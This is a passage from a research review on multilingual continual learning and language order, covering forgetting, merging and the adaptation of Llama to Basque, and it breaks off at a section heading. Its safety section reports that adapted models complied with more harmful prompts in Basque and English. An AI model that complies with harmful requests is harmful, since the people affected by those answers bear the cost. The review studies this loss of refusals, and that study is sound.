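The task was slot filling, which voice assistants use to pick out the details of a command. Given "set an alarm for seven tomorrow", the model should label "seven" as a time and "tomorrow" as a date. The dataset, MASSIVE, has 11,500 training commands in each language. The model was XLM-R, a text encoder with 278 million parameters, pretrained on about 100 languages. Scores are F1, computed over labels instead of words.

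This task is very different from open-ended instruction following. XLM-R picks its labels from a fixed list shared by all 52 languages. It writes no text, so a slot-filling test can't show whether a model would reply in the wrong language, ramble or comply with a harmful request. The training was also unusually long, with up to 50 passes over each language's data, or 100 with LoRA. The experiment is useful for comparing ways of training on the same data, but not for predicting how many points a chatbot would lose.

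| Training | Trainable parameters (millions) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All languages together, all weights | 278 | 75.0 |
| All languages together, one LoRA adapter | 5 | 74.2 |
| One language at a time, all weights | 278 | 66.2 |
| One language at a time, one LoRA adapter | 5 | 60.2 |
| A separate LoRA adapter for each language | 278 | 72.1 |
| A separate model for each language | 14,458 | 73.0 |

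The two rows with a single adapter (the matrices that LoRA adds) best isolate the effect of order. The rank-32 adapter scored 74.2 when it learned the languages together and 60.2 when it learned them one at a time. Its five million parameters were evidently enough for all 52 languages, so limited capacity can't explain the 14-point gap. Raising the rank to 256 gave the adapter eight times as many parameters, but the sequential score stayed at 60.2.

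Updating all the weights in sequence lowered scores less, by about 9 points compared with joint training. Backward transfer was also less negative, at −0.08 for full updates and between −0.12 and −0.14 for the shared adapter, on a scale where a perfect F1 is 1. Freezing the original weights did not reduce forgetting.

Separate adapters on the same frozen model share no trained weights, so training one can neither worsen nor improve another. This lack of transfer may be why they scored 2 points below the joint adapter. The system also has to identify the language of each command before it can choose an adapter. Khelli and colleagues recommend sharing some parameters, which presumably means this arrangement of a common base with separate adapters, since the fully shared adapter did worst.

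The gap between joint and sequential training was already known. *Cross-lingual Lifelong Learning* (2022) had reported effects of language order and dataset size across six languages. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* (Winata, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended the sequence to 51 languages, also with XLM-R, and found that forgetting depended heavily on the task. Backward transfer was −3.15 points for identifying the intent of a command, −7.92 for slot filling and −16.90 for finding names of people, places and organisations in text (on a different dataset, with 40 languages). Because the same model can forget five times as much on one task as on another, none of these figures is a safe guide to forgetting in instruction following.

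Their remedy was to lower the learning rate at the start of each new language:

lrₜ = max(lr_min, γ · lrₜ₋₁), with γ below 1

On the name-finding task, this alone reduced the loss from 16.90 points to 4.19. Replay alone reduced it only to 10.75, and the two together reduced it to 3.79. Average scores on languages not yet added also rose, from 67.8 to 77.0, so the smaller updates did not stop the model from generalising. Winata and colleagues also tried training on 10 or 30 languages jointly before adding the rest one at a time, which resembles adding a language to a finished multilingual model. Starting with more languages led to a higher final score, but performance still dropped sharply when the first single language was added.

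### Script, family and what came last

Khelli and colleagues ran their sequences in five orders. The first went from the languages with the most XLM-R pretraining data to those with the least. The other four were shuffled, but the fifth ended with the six most destructive languages, which were Traditional Chinese, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer and Armenian. The published scores are averages over all five orders, so we can't tell from them whether leaving the destructive languages until last helped.

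The main finding is that models forget languages in non-Latin scripts more. Khelli and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer suits Latin alphabets better, and that languages with many word pieces in common reinforce one another. But their main measure is the average score on the languages learned so far, taken just after a given language's stage, minus the average from one or more stages earlier. A negative value for Chinese therefore means that training on Chinese lowered the average. It doesn't show that the model later forgot Chinese, although Khelli and colleagues interpret it both ways.

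The evidence that adding a language can harm others is fairly convincing. In the first order, Chinese was added eighteenth and lowered the scores of most other languages, while Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, improved. The script rule has exceptions, though, since Greek has its own alphabet and was among the languages with the best values.

German appeared to be the most helpful language to add, but Khelli and colleagues suspect that this was due to its place in the sequence. The language orders support this explanation, since German came right after Japanese in the first order and right after Chinese in the third. Some of the improvement attributed to German may therefore be a recovery that any European language would have started.

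Better-resourced languages were not more resistant to forgetting either. Khelli and colleagues divided the languages into three groups by vitality, a combination of speaker numbers, available data and digital presence. Compared with joint training, sequential training of all the weights lowered scores by 9.7 points in the low group, 8.2 in the middle and 9.2 in the high. The high-vitality group had the lowest scores after sequential training, but it also had the lowest scores when each language had its own model, so forgetting does not explain why it ranked last.

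Whether a language was in the pretraining data may affect forgetting more than its script does. *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025) describes training models to detect euphemisms in one language and then another. After training on English, XLM-R's F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.791 in Chinese and from 0.809 to 0.490 in Yoruba. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but XLM-R's pretraining data did not include it. The pretraining data for mBERT, another encoder, did include Yoruba, and its F1 in Yoruba fell only from 0.800 to 0.678.

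Forgetting in Llama has a similar mixture of causes. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, Urdu or Galician. On XNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hindi fell from 49.0 to between 33.9 and 35.8, hardly better than guessing, while English never lost more than about 5 points. Training on Urdu, which is very close to Hindi except in script, preserved Hindi scores no better than training on Swahili. The difference in script may explain this, but Hindi also had far less pretraining data than English, and none of the three new datasets contained Hindi. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports similar losses in languages absent from fine-tuning.

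Winata and colleagues tested whether it helps to teach related languages together, since they might support each other. They added all the languages of one family before moving to the next, and the final scores were about the same as with random order.

An experiment with four languages suggests why. In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023), Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues trained language models from scratch on English and then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in every possible order, using the same amount of text for each language. These are the losses of the smallest model, which has 126 million parameters (lower is better).

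| Order after English | Final loss on English | Final loss, mean of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic, Norwegian, Danish | 3.16 | 3.68 |
| Norwegian, Icelandic, Danish | 3.17 | 3.66 |
| Danish, Icelandic, Norwegian | 3.35 | 3.67 |
| Icelandic, Danish, Norwegian | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic | 4.31 | 4.26 |
| Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic | 4.31 | 4.26 |
| All four together | 2.75 | 2.89 |

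The final loss on English depended almost entirely on which language came last. The order of the two languages before it made a difference of 0.01 at most. If the same is true of longer sequences, sorting 40 languages by family would change little, because any order ends with only one or two of them. Joint training did far better than every sequence, even though it used 105,000 steps and the sequences used 140,000. Models with up to ten times as many parameters had lower losses but showed the same pattern of forgetting.

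The damage was also reversible. The English score was 4.43 after a stage of Icelandic and fell back to 3.20 after a stage of Danish (lower is better). Some of this recovery was accidental replay, since about 1.3% of the Danish texts were in English, compared with 0.5% of the Icelandic texts. But replay doesn't fully explain the results, because 3.2% of the Norwegian texts were in English and Norwegian helped less than Danish. Syntactic similarity is also consistent with the results. The English test is a little strange, because a model trained only on Danish scored 3.34 on it, better than the 3.45 of a model trained only on English.

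A quick recovery makes sense if the model had stopped using English but still knew it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction by pretraining small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuning them on text generated with some of its rules removed. The models soon stopped using the removed rules when generating text, but they could still interpret them in a given text for orders of magnitude more steps. The same gap appeared in a model pretrained on two natural languages and fine-tuned on one.

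The period before a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the period before it lost the underlying knowledge was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first period and quadruple the second. This may partly explain why Winata and colleagues' falling learning rate worked so well.

### Galician and Swahili: in series, merged or together

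Owodunni and Kumar then added two languages to Llama, using a variant of LoRA called LayRA. Earlier research suggests that multilingual models handle the input language in their first layers, do most of their reasoning in something close to English in the middle layers, and return to the target language in the last layers. LayRA therefore places adapters only in the first ten layers and the last two. It also trains the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.

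The experiment compared three ways of adding Galician and Swahili. Parallel addition trains the model on both languages at once. Series addition trains it on one and then the other. Merging trains two copies of Llama, one on each language, and averages their weights. The averages below cover XNLI, XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a story) and XCOPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect).

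| Method | English | Galician | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 72.1 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Series, Galician then Swahili | 70.6 | 60.4 | 53.9 |
| Series, Swahili then Galician | 71.5 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| Merged | 72.7 | 60.2 | 52.7 |

The model learned both new languages best when Owodunni and Kumar added them in parallel, and they treat parallel addition as the upper bound for the other methods. When they added the languages one after the other, the order changed the score for each new language by less than half a point, partly because they added only half of the second stage's weight change. When they added more of it, Swahili improved and Galician got worse.

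They write that merging matches or even surpasses parallel addition. The two do match on XNLI and XCOPA, where their averages over all languages are within a quarter of a point. The merged model also stayed closest to the original Llama's 73.4 in English. But it learned the least Swahili, gaining 2.7 points over the original, while parallel addition gained 6.4. Averaging should have roughly this effect, because it halves each language's changes.

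The table leaves out a fourth test, PAWS-X, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The merged model's printed PAWS-X scores match the original Llama's to two decimal places in English, Spanish, French, Swahili and Galician. That looks like a copying error, and it accounts for the largest apparent success of merging.

All of these comparisons used base models and raw text. To get a model that follows instructions, Owodunni and Kumar took the difference between the adapted and original base weights, multiplied it by 0.7 and added it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This raised XNLI scores in Swahili, Urdu and Galician. Scores on school mathematics rose in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician. The arithmetic takes little compute and adds a language without instruction data, but they did not compare series, merged and parallel addition on the instruct models.

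### Order in pretraining

Pretraining experiments can control order more strictly, because the experimenter chooses all of the model's training data. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Every model spent the first half of training on one language. Half of the models then switched entirely to the other language, and the rest trained on an equal mix of both.

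After a complete switch, loss on the first language rose sharply and stayed high, whereas with the mix it kept falling slowly. The rise in English loss was smallest when the new language was Dutch and largest when it was Greek. Yet some knowledge of grammar survived the switch. In the Dutch and Spanish pairs, a sentence in the first language still made a sentence with the same structure more likely in the second.

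*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) also reports that models quickly lost their first language after switching to a second, unless training continued to include the first. Models that learned both languages together from the start ended up no better at the second, and sometimes worse, than models that learned it after the first. So in these two-language experiments, the reason to mix languages is to keep the old one rather than to learn the new one better.

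A complete switch is an extreme schedule, and a developer would more often start with English and then train on all the languages, English included. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) tested this with four 3-billion-parameter models. The first trained on the full multilingual mixture throughout. The second trained only on English for the first quarter of training. The third did the same, then spent the next quarter on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The fourth began with those four languages.

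Each time new languages were added, loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. The average loss on the remaining languages took different paths but ended at about the same level in all four models. English ended with a lower loss when it came first, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of English tokens in those runs. The models that started with English trained on the other languages for less time and still caught up, which is mildly encouraging for English-first schedules.

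Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, kept the amount of data in each language fixed as well. They trained models with about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia. This budget comes from the BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to roughly as much language as a child might encounter. One dominant language made up 50% to 90% of the text. In the staged version, the model trained first on only the dominant language, then on an equal mixture of all three. The mixed version shuffled the same text together. Both versions used all of the text ten times.

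Mixing won in all 15 comparisons. The table gives its lead in points, averaged over tests in the three languages.

| Share of the text in the first stage | English first | Dutch first | Chinese first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 3.29 | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| 85% | 1.93 | 1.81 | 3.22 |

Each setting had only one run, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.12 means nothing by itself, but fifteen results in the same direction are harder to dismiss. The disagreement with Foroutan and colleagues is also smaller than it seems. They too gave a quarter of training to the first stage, and in the first row, which uses that share, starting with English or Chinese did almost no harm.

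The largest gap came with 80% English and 10% each of Dutch and Chinese, where the mixed model averaged 46.51 and the staged one 43.22. Their English scores were nearly equal, at 48.51 mixed and 48.67 staged. Dutch was 46.59 mixed and 40.81 staged, and Chinese was 44.42 mixed and 40.19 staged. The staged model averaged lower because it learned the later languages poorly, not because it forgot earlier ones.

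The learning rate may be part of the cause. It followed a cosine decay schedule, and the second stage continued that schedule from where the first had stopped. If one curve covered both stages, the learning rate was already below a quarter of its peak when Dutch and Chinese appeared. Restarting the schedule for the second stage would test this, but could cause more forgetting in English.

*Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compared five schedules across 285 bilingual models, with English always the second language. Loss on the first language jumped when English was introduced, then partly fell back. The jump was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German. With 100 million tokens, a constant half-and-half mixture gave the best English grammar, averaging 61.6 against 56.3 for the next-best schedule. This is weaker evidence about order, because the mixture had 50% English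 and the other schedules had between 10% and 33.5%. Still, the next-best schedule had only 20% English, spread in bursts throughout training, and it beat schedules that had more English but introduced it only halfway through.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

The weakness that Hwang and colleagues found should matter less in instruction tuning. Their models had no training on Dutch or Chinese until the second stage, so that stage had to teach the languages themselves. A modern base model has usually been trained on a good deal of text in both, and the later stage only has to teach it to follow instructions in them. A language that is nearly absent from pretraining is closer to the case Hwang and colleagues studied, and the results for Yoruba suggest that such a language is also the easiest to forget after it has been learned.

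Instruction tuning is also much shorter than the training in Gogoulou and colleagues' experiment, where each stage covered about 36 million sequences of text. In *LangGPS*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on fewer than 98,000 instructions in 31 languages. If Luo and colleagues are right, a short stage would leave most of the model's knowledge of earlier languages intact, and a little replay could make it usable again.

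That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the habits that instruction tuning teaches can change quickly. A model that still understands Hindi may stop answering in Hindi, or stop refusing harmful requests in it, and for the user the effect is the same as if the model had lost the skill.

The limited evidence from real instruction tuning agrees with the evidence from pretraining. Mofakhami and colleagues got better results from mixing languages than from training on them in sequence. Ye and colleagues trained on all the languages in one run and varied the order of individual examples according to how clearly the model's internal representations separated the languages. Interleaving examples with clear and unclear separation gave the most stable gains. But their experiment did not put one language before another, so it supports shuffling in general more than any claim about training on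 English first.

Order can also affect how far safety training spreads across languages. *From One to Many* (2024) tested two methods for making a model's output less toxic, adding six languages one at a time. With one method, adding French, English and Spanish strongly benefited other languages when the sequence began with French, but not when it began with English. Two orders are not enough to tell whether starting with French or some other difference between the sequences was responsible.

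## Teaching Basque before, after or together with instruction following

A model can't follow instructions in a language it barely knows, so building a Basque assistant requires teaching the model both Basque, through ordinary text, and how to follow instructions. Developers usually teach the language first. Corral, Sarasua Antero and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, tried only this order, using Llama 3.1. Training on about 600 million words of Basque raised the base model's language-understanding scores by more than 12 points, and training on machine-translated instructions and preference pairs then raised instruction-following scores by 24 points.

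Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared teaching Basque first, teaching instruction following first, and teaching both together. Basque suits the purpose because the web contains roughly a thousand times less Basque than English, and no large set of Basque instructions existed. They found that teaching Basque first was no better than teaching both together, and that starting from Meta's English instruct model worked better than either. The first result is a fair test of order. The second is much weaker evidence about order, though it is useful to anyone building such a model.

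### Three starting models and three kinds of data

The smaller models all have 8 billion parameters and one of three starting points. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B. The Basque base model is the same model after further pretraining on Basque text. The instruct model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sainz and colleagues then trained these models on combinations of three kinds of data:

- The Basque text consists of 4.3 million documents from news sites, Wikipedia and web crawls, about 3.5 billion tokens in all.
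- The English instructions are a million examples (350 million tokens) that the instruct model generated itself. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it makes up a request, which it then answers.
- The Basque instructions (503 million tokens) are translations of the English ones by the Basque base model. The quality was generally good, but a request to translate a sentence into English could turn into a request to translate it into Basque.

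They avoided existing instruction datasets because many contain answers from stronger models. A model tuned on such data might beat Llama's instruct model simply by imitating a stronger model.

Three starting models and three kinds of data, each present or absent, give 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations. Sainz and colleagues dropped six. Two were the untouched base models, which can't hold a conversation. Three others would have repeated earlier training or reproduced the Basque base model. The sixth was the base model trained on English instructions alone, and they used Meta's instruct model in its place. The remaining 18 configurations were the untouched instruct model and 17 new models. When a configuration included both Basque text and instructions, they mixed the two in a single run. Each run made four passes over its data, and all runs used the same peak learning rate.

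### Benchmarks and 12,890 human preferences

They tested the models on 27 benchmarks: 14 in Basque, 9 in English and 4 in Spanish. The Basque benchmarks cover reading, common sense, school mathematics, grammar and general knowledge. Several come from Basque sources, including official language exams and questions about local culture.

They also ran a public arena for two weeks, and about 1,680 Basque speakers gave 12,890 preferences. Each participant wrote a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and judged which answer had better content and which was in better Basque. If the two judgments conflicted, the participant also chose an overall winner. Most participants had a degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. Some people voted carelessly to win the prizes offered for activity, and the organisers banned those they caught.

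The arena included 21 chatbots: the 18 small models, one adapted 70-billion-parameter Llama, and two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sainz and colleagues turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), with score = 1000 + 400θᵢ

By this formula, a lead of 25 points means winning about 51.6% of the time, so small gaps in score reflect very small differences in quality. The 90% intervals extend roughly 13 points either side of most scores. The average Basque benchmark score ranked the models in much the same order as the arena (a rank correlation above 0.8), while the English and Spanish averages were poor predictors of which chatbots Basque speakers would prefer.

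### Basque first, together or last

| Measure and instructions used | Basque first | Together | Instruct model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque benchmarks, English instructions | 60.9 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
| Basque benchmarks, Basque instructions | 59.6 | 59.0 | 63.7 |
| Basque benchmarks, both | 61.0 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Arena, English instructions | 1005 | 1017 | 1038 |
| Arena, Basque instructions | 991 | 985 | 1050 |
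| Arena, both | 1008 | 1025 | 1050 |

The Basque-first models started from the Basque base model and trained on instructions alone. The "together" models started from the ordinary base model and trained on Basque text and instructions in one run. Both groups therefore had the same Basque text, instructions and original weights. The benchmark averages differ by at most 0.6 points, and neither order is consistently better. In the arena, the "together" models score higher in two of the three comparisons, by 12 and 17 points, but the intervals overlap.

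This is one of the better-controlled tests of order in the literature, but Sainz and colleagues trained the Basque base model with different software and hardware from the rest. They also trained each configuration only once, so chance could hide a real difference of about a point. Still, they seem right to conclude that there is no good reason to separate the two steps.

The models needed training on Basque text, whatever the order of training. After training on both sets of instructions, the instruct model averaged 57.5 on the Basque benchmarks without the text and 64.2 with it. The gap was widest on questions about Basque culture, where the model scored 43.1 without the text and 65.6 with it. Translated instructions evidently teach a model to answer in Basque but contain little knowledge particular to Basque speakers. Training the Basque base model on the same text again did not help.

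### How much of the instruct model's lead is order?

The models that started from the instruct model score highest throughout the table. Sainz and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach instruction following in English first and the new language afterwards. But Meta also gave the instruct model far more and better post-training, using resources that a university group cannot match. The other two groups of models had only the million synthetic examples, which roughly reproduce what Meta's model can do.

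The size of the lead suggests that it comes from this head start. Before any training on Basque, the instruct model averaged 51.8 on the Basque benchmarks and the base model 48.4, a gap of 3.4 points. After training with the same data, the models that started from the instruct model led the "together" models by 3.3 points with English instructions, 4.8 with Basque ones and 3.0 with both, so the gap stayed about the same or grew a little. The individual tests fit this explanation less well. With both sets of instructions, the lead shrank from 12 points to 8 on Belebele, a reading test, and from 19 points to 2 in school mathematics.

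Sainz and colleagues have an answer to this. They cite earlier research in which base models tuned on instructions sampled from an instruct model did about as well as the instruct model itself. If the copy is as good as the original, then Meta's extra post-training can't explain the lead. However, in their own experiment the copy fell short even in English. The "together" model with English instructions scored 79.2 on English school mathematics and 85.9 on English Belebele, compared with 87.2 and 92.7 for Meta's model. (It was learning Basque at the same time, which may account for some of the shortfall.)

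Tuning the base model on their own English instructions first and on Basque text afterwards would have settled this, but they used Meta's instruct model in place of the first step. A base model tuned in that order would have had the same data as the other two groups, only in a different order. If it had matched the models that started from Meta's instruct model, order would be the likely explanation, and if it had matched the "together" models, the explanation would be Meta's post-training.

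*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adapting Llama-3.1-8B to seven languages, including Bengali and Telugu, using ordinary text without instructions. One route trained the instruct model directly on the text. The other trained the base model on it and then added the "chat vector", the difference between Meta's instruct and base weights. Both routes therefore benefit from Meta's post-training. On IFEval in English, the direct route scored about 0.34 and the chat vector 0.38. On school mathematics, the chat vector scored higher than the direct route in Bengali (0.31 to 0.26) but lower in Telugu (0.24 to 0.28). With Qwen2.5-7B, the chat vector led in Bengali by 0.60 to 0.39 and tied in Telugu.

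So starting from the instruct model had no consistent advantage once both routes included the same post-training. This evidence is indirect, because adding a vector isn't the same as a stage of training, and Yamaguchi and colleagues updated only the embeddings, the output layer and the top and bottom two layers. The direct route improved greatly when they blended the adapted model with the original instruct model and restored the weights for the tokens that mark turns in a chat. On Llama, this raised the IFEval score to 0.47 and the mathematics score to 0.51 in Bengali and 0.41 in Telugu.

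The same Basque research group later tried adding weights too. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, combined Meta's instruct model with a Basque base model:

θ = θ_base + w₁(θ_instruct − θ_base) + w₂(θ_Basque − θ_base)

Merging adds the two skills together, so neither comes first. The merged model averaged 61.5 on Basque benchmarks and 50.7 on a Basque version of IFEval, compared with 61.8 and 46.8 for the 8B Basque model that Sainz and colleagues had released. It needed no Basque instructions and no further training of the instruct model. But a plain weighted average of the two models scored only 40.0 on IFEval. The best merging method also varied with the language and the model, so a developer would need a good test in the target language to choose one.

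Starting from a released instruct model worked better in the Basque project than in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, where Llama's scores collapsed in English and other languages. One likely reason is that the Basque project's instructions came from the instruct model itself, so training on them did not pull it towards the style of a weaker or different model. This fits the idea that similar data protects a model, although the learning rate and the large share of ordinary text could also matter.

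Developers have begun to use the approach at a much larger scale. *Jais 3* (2026) trained six Arabic models with up to 375 billion parameters, each starting from a fully post-trained model. It mixed in some of the starting model's own training data, including examples of reasoning and tool use, to preserve that model's skills. Arabic scores rose by 9 to 35 points over the starting models. The original data was available because the starting models' developers had published it or the recipes for making it, which Meta has not done for Llama. *Jais 3* did not report a version that started from the base models, so its results don't help separate the effect of order from that of post-training.

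### What the instructions protected

Training the instruct model on Basque text alone is the riskiest option, because the data contains no example conversations to help the model retain its conversational ability. The averages below cover the four tests that exist in all three languages (reading, school mathematics, general knowledge and story endings).

| Added to the instruct model | Basque | English | Spanish | Arena |
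|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 722 |
| Basque text | 62.0 | 76.7 | 69.2 | 942 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 65.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 1038 |
| Basque text and Basque instructions | 63.0 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 1050 |
| Basque text and both | 64.9 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 1050 |

Adding English or Basque instructions raised the arena score by about 100 points over training on Basque text alone. The instruct model generated the English instructions, so training on them is a form of replay. They made up about 9% of the tokens when mixed with the Basque text. The clearest benefit was in English mathematics, where the score fell from 87.2 to 68.4 after training on Basque text alone, but only to 81.2 with English instructions and to 84.8 with both sets.

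Replay did not prevent losses on every test. On English story endings, the instruct model scored 83.5 originally and 83.3 after training on Basque text alone, but 76.3 when the training also included English instructions. Scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, followed the same pattern, at 81.3, 80.2 and 74.6. The Basque text can't be the cause of the drop, since the model trained on both sets of instructions without it scored even lower, at 69.5 on story endings and 72.3 on PIQA. These tests check which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, whereas the mathematics test requires it to write out a solution. Training on a million chat replies may have shifted those probabilities without making the model worse at reasoning about stories when asked.

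Sainz and colleagues report slightly smaller losses in other languages with both sets of instructions (3.6 points in English and 3.8 in Spanish) than with English instructions alone (4.7 and 4.1), although they write that English instructions gave the smallest losses. Even after these losses, training that started from the instruct model finished ahead of the "together" model with both sets of instructions, whose averages rose during training to 76.4 in English and 69.4 in Spanish.

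English instructions may have helped with Basque as well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that leaving out English during further pretraining harmed the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, in experiments with Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. It also worsened results on tasks in the new language, even though the model predicted text in that language about as well as with English included. Nearly all the Basque benchmarks here put five examples in the prompt, so the same effect could explain why English instructions raised the average more than Basque ones did.

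The gain from using both languages instead of English alone was tiny. On the full set of Basque benchmarks, it was 0.1 points for the Basque-first models, 0.4 for the "together" models and almost nothing for the instruct start. In the arena, it was between 3 and 12 points. The bilingual set also had more than twice as many tokens. Sainz and colleagues argue that quantity didn't cause the gain, because four million English instructions did about as well as one million in a preliminary test. Yet models trained on the larger set scored 0.6 points higher at four passes, which is more than the benchmark gain from using both languages. They chose the smaller set partly because the larger one seemed to produce worse answers in a small internal arena.

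The "together" model trained on Basque text and only English instructions scored 1017 in the arena, ahead of the 985 for the same model with only Basque instructions. It had seen no examples of a request and answer in Basque, apart from any that happened to be in the web text. Instruction following evidently transferred from English to Basque once the model knew enough Basque. The quality of the translations may have held back the version with only Basque instructions.

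Losses in related languages were more serious on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Valero and colleagues compared the released Basque 8B model with Meta's instruct model and found that the Basque score rose from 40.2 to 46.8, but Spanish fell from 63.8 to 57.1, Catalan from 52.0 to 46.7 and Galician from 58.7 to 48.4. Many Basque speakers also use Spanish, so the drop of nearly 7 points in Spanish could matter to the model's intended users.

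Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model, lost less of its English and Spanish when Sainz and colleagues adapted it with Basque text and English instructions. Its average on the Basque benchmarks rose from 67.6 to 76.5, while its English score on the four shared tests fell from 88.4 to 86.8. Its Spanish score fell from 88.2 to 86.8, excluding the general knowledge test, where the adapted model's score looks like an error. The adapted model scored 1141 in the arena, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1153 and GPT-4o at 1188, and matched both on the quality of its Basque.

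### Safety on a very small test

None of this training aimed to teach refusals. Sainz and colleagues expected models that started from the instruct model to keep the refusals that Meta had trained into it, and wrote a small test to check this. The test has 50 prompts in Basque, with English translations, about self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. Some prompts are clearly harmful and others only look harmful. Three people labelled the answers and agreed on about 97% of the answers to harmful prompts.

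Sainz and colleagues report harmful compliance rates as percentages, all multiples of 4. This suggests that 25 of the prompts were harmful, and the counts below assume that number. The adapted models were all trained on Basque text and English instructions.

| Model | Complied in Basque | Complied in English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B instruct model, before adaptation | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| 8B, adapted from the instruct model | 6 (24%) | 4 (16%) |
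| 8B, adapted from the base model | 11 (44%) | 5 (20%) |
| 70B instruct model, before adaptation | 5 (20%) | 2 (8%) |
| 70B, adapted from the instruct model | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |

The models showed almost no over-refusal. The 8B model adapted from the base model refused 4% of the harmless prompts in English, presumably one prompt, and no other model refused any in either language.

With 25 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 4 points. A 95% interval runs from about 12% to 43% for the 24% rate, and from about 27% to 63% for the 44% rate. Because every model answered the same prompts, a comparison can be more precise than these intervals suggest, but not precise enough to establish the smaller differences. The 70B model's improvement in Basque is a net change of four prompts. Even if no prompt changed in the opposite direction, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in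 eight. The same applies to the 8B model's rise from 2 to 6. The gap between 6 and 11, which tests the effect of the starting point, could also be due to chance. Only the difference between the unadapted model's 2 and the base start's 11 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

The 8B instruct model appeared to become less safe in Basque after adaptation, while the 70B model appeared to become safer. Sainz and colleagues explain the 8B model's original 8% by saying that its comprehension of Basque was so poor that its answers were incoherent and therefore harmless. The first version of *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, from June 2025, called this the likely reason, and the later version states it as fact.

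The explanation is plausible. The unadapted 8B model came last in the arena by a wide margin, so its Basque was certainly poor, and the unadapted 70B model was better at Basque and complied with more harmful requests. But the labels don't separate refusals from incoherent answers, so the results can't confirm the explanation. The explanation also attributes opposite changes to better Basque. The small model supposedly complied more because it could now give a usable answer, and the large model complied less, presumably because it could now recognise a request that it would have refused in English. Both could be true, but then a developer couldn't predict from an improvement in a model's Basque whether the model would become more or less safe.

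Poor comprehension can't explain the English results. The 8B instruct model was already proficient in English before adaptation, yet the number of harmful English prompts it complied with rose from 1 to 4. If that rise is real, training on Basque weakened the model's existing refusals, much as fine-tuning on small harmless datasets does in other experiments.

BBQ, a test of social bias, gives firmer evidence that some of Meta's post-training survived, because it has far more items than the safety test. Its questions are designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In Basque, accuracy was 71.0 for the unadapted 8B instruct model, 70.8 after adaptation and 51.7 for the model adapted from the base model. In English, the scores were 87.7, 87.1 and 72.4. BBQ also requires careful reading, which the instruct model was already better at before adaptation, so not all of the gap between the two adapted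 models reflects bias.

Sainz and colleagues did not run the safety test on any of the Basque-first models, so their experiment doesn't show whether teaching Basque before instruction following leads to more or fewer refusals than teaching the two together.

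## How much non-English data a joint mixture needs

In most of the experiments so far, mixing languages in one run did about as well as staging them, or better. A developer who mixes them still has to decide how much of the data should be in languages other than English. Non-English examples cost more, so it matters whether a model needs dozens of them or tens of thousands.

Researchers have used two designs to test how much non-English data a joint mixture needs. A replacement design keeps the total number of examples fixed and swaps English examples for ones in other languages. An addition design keeps all the English examples and adds the others. For example, if a developer has 5,000 English examples and translates 1,000 of them into Hindi, the model trains on 4,000 English and 1,000 Hindi examples under replacement, or 5,000 English and 1,000 Hindi examples under addition.

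Both designs have a confound. If English gets worse after a replacement, the cause may be interference from Hindi or just the loss of 1,000 English examples. An improvement in all scores after an addition could come from the second language or from a fifth more data and training steps. Replacement matters to a developer with a fixed budget, while addition matters to one who already has the English data and is deciding whether translations are worth adding.

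### Forty examples out of 4,640

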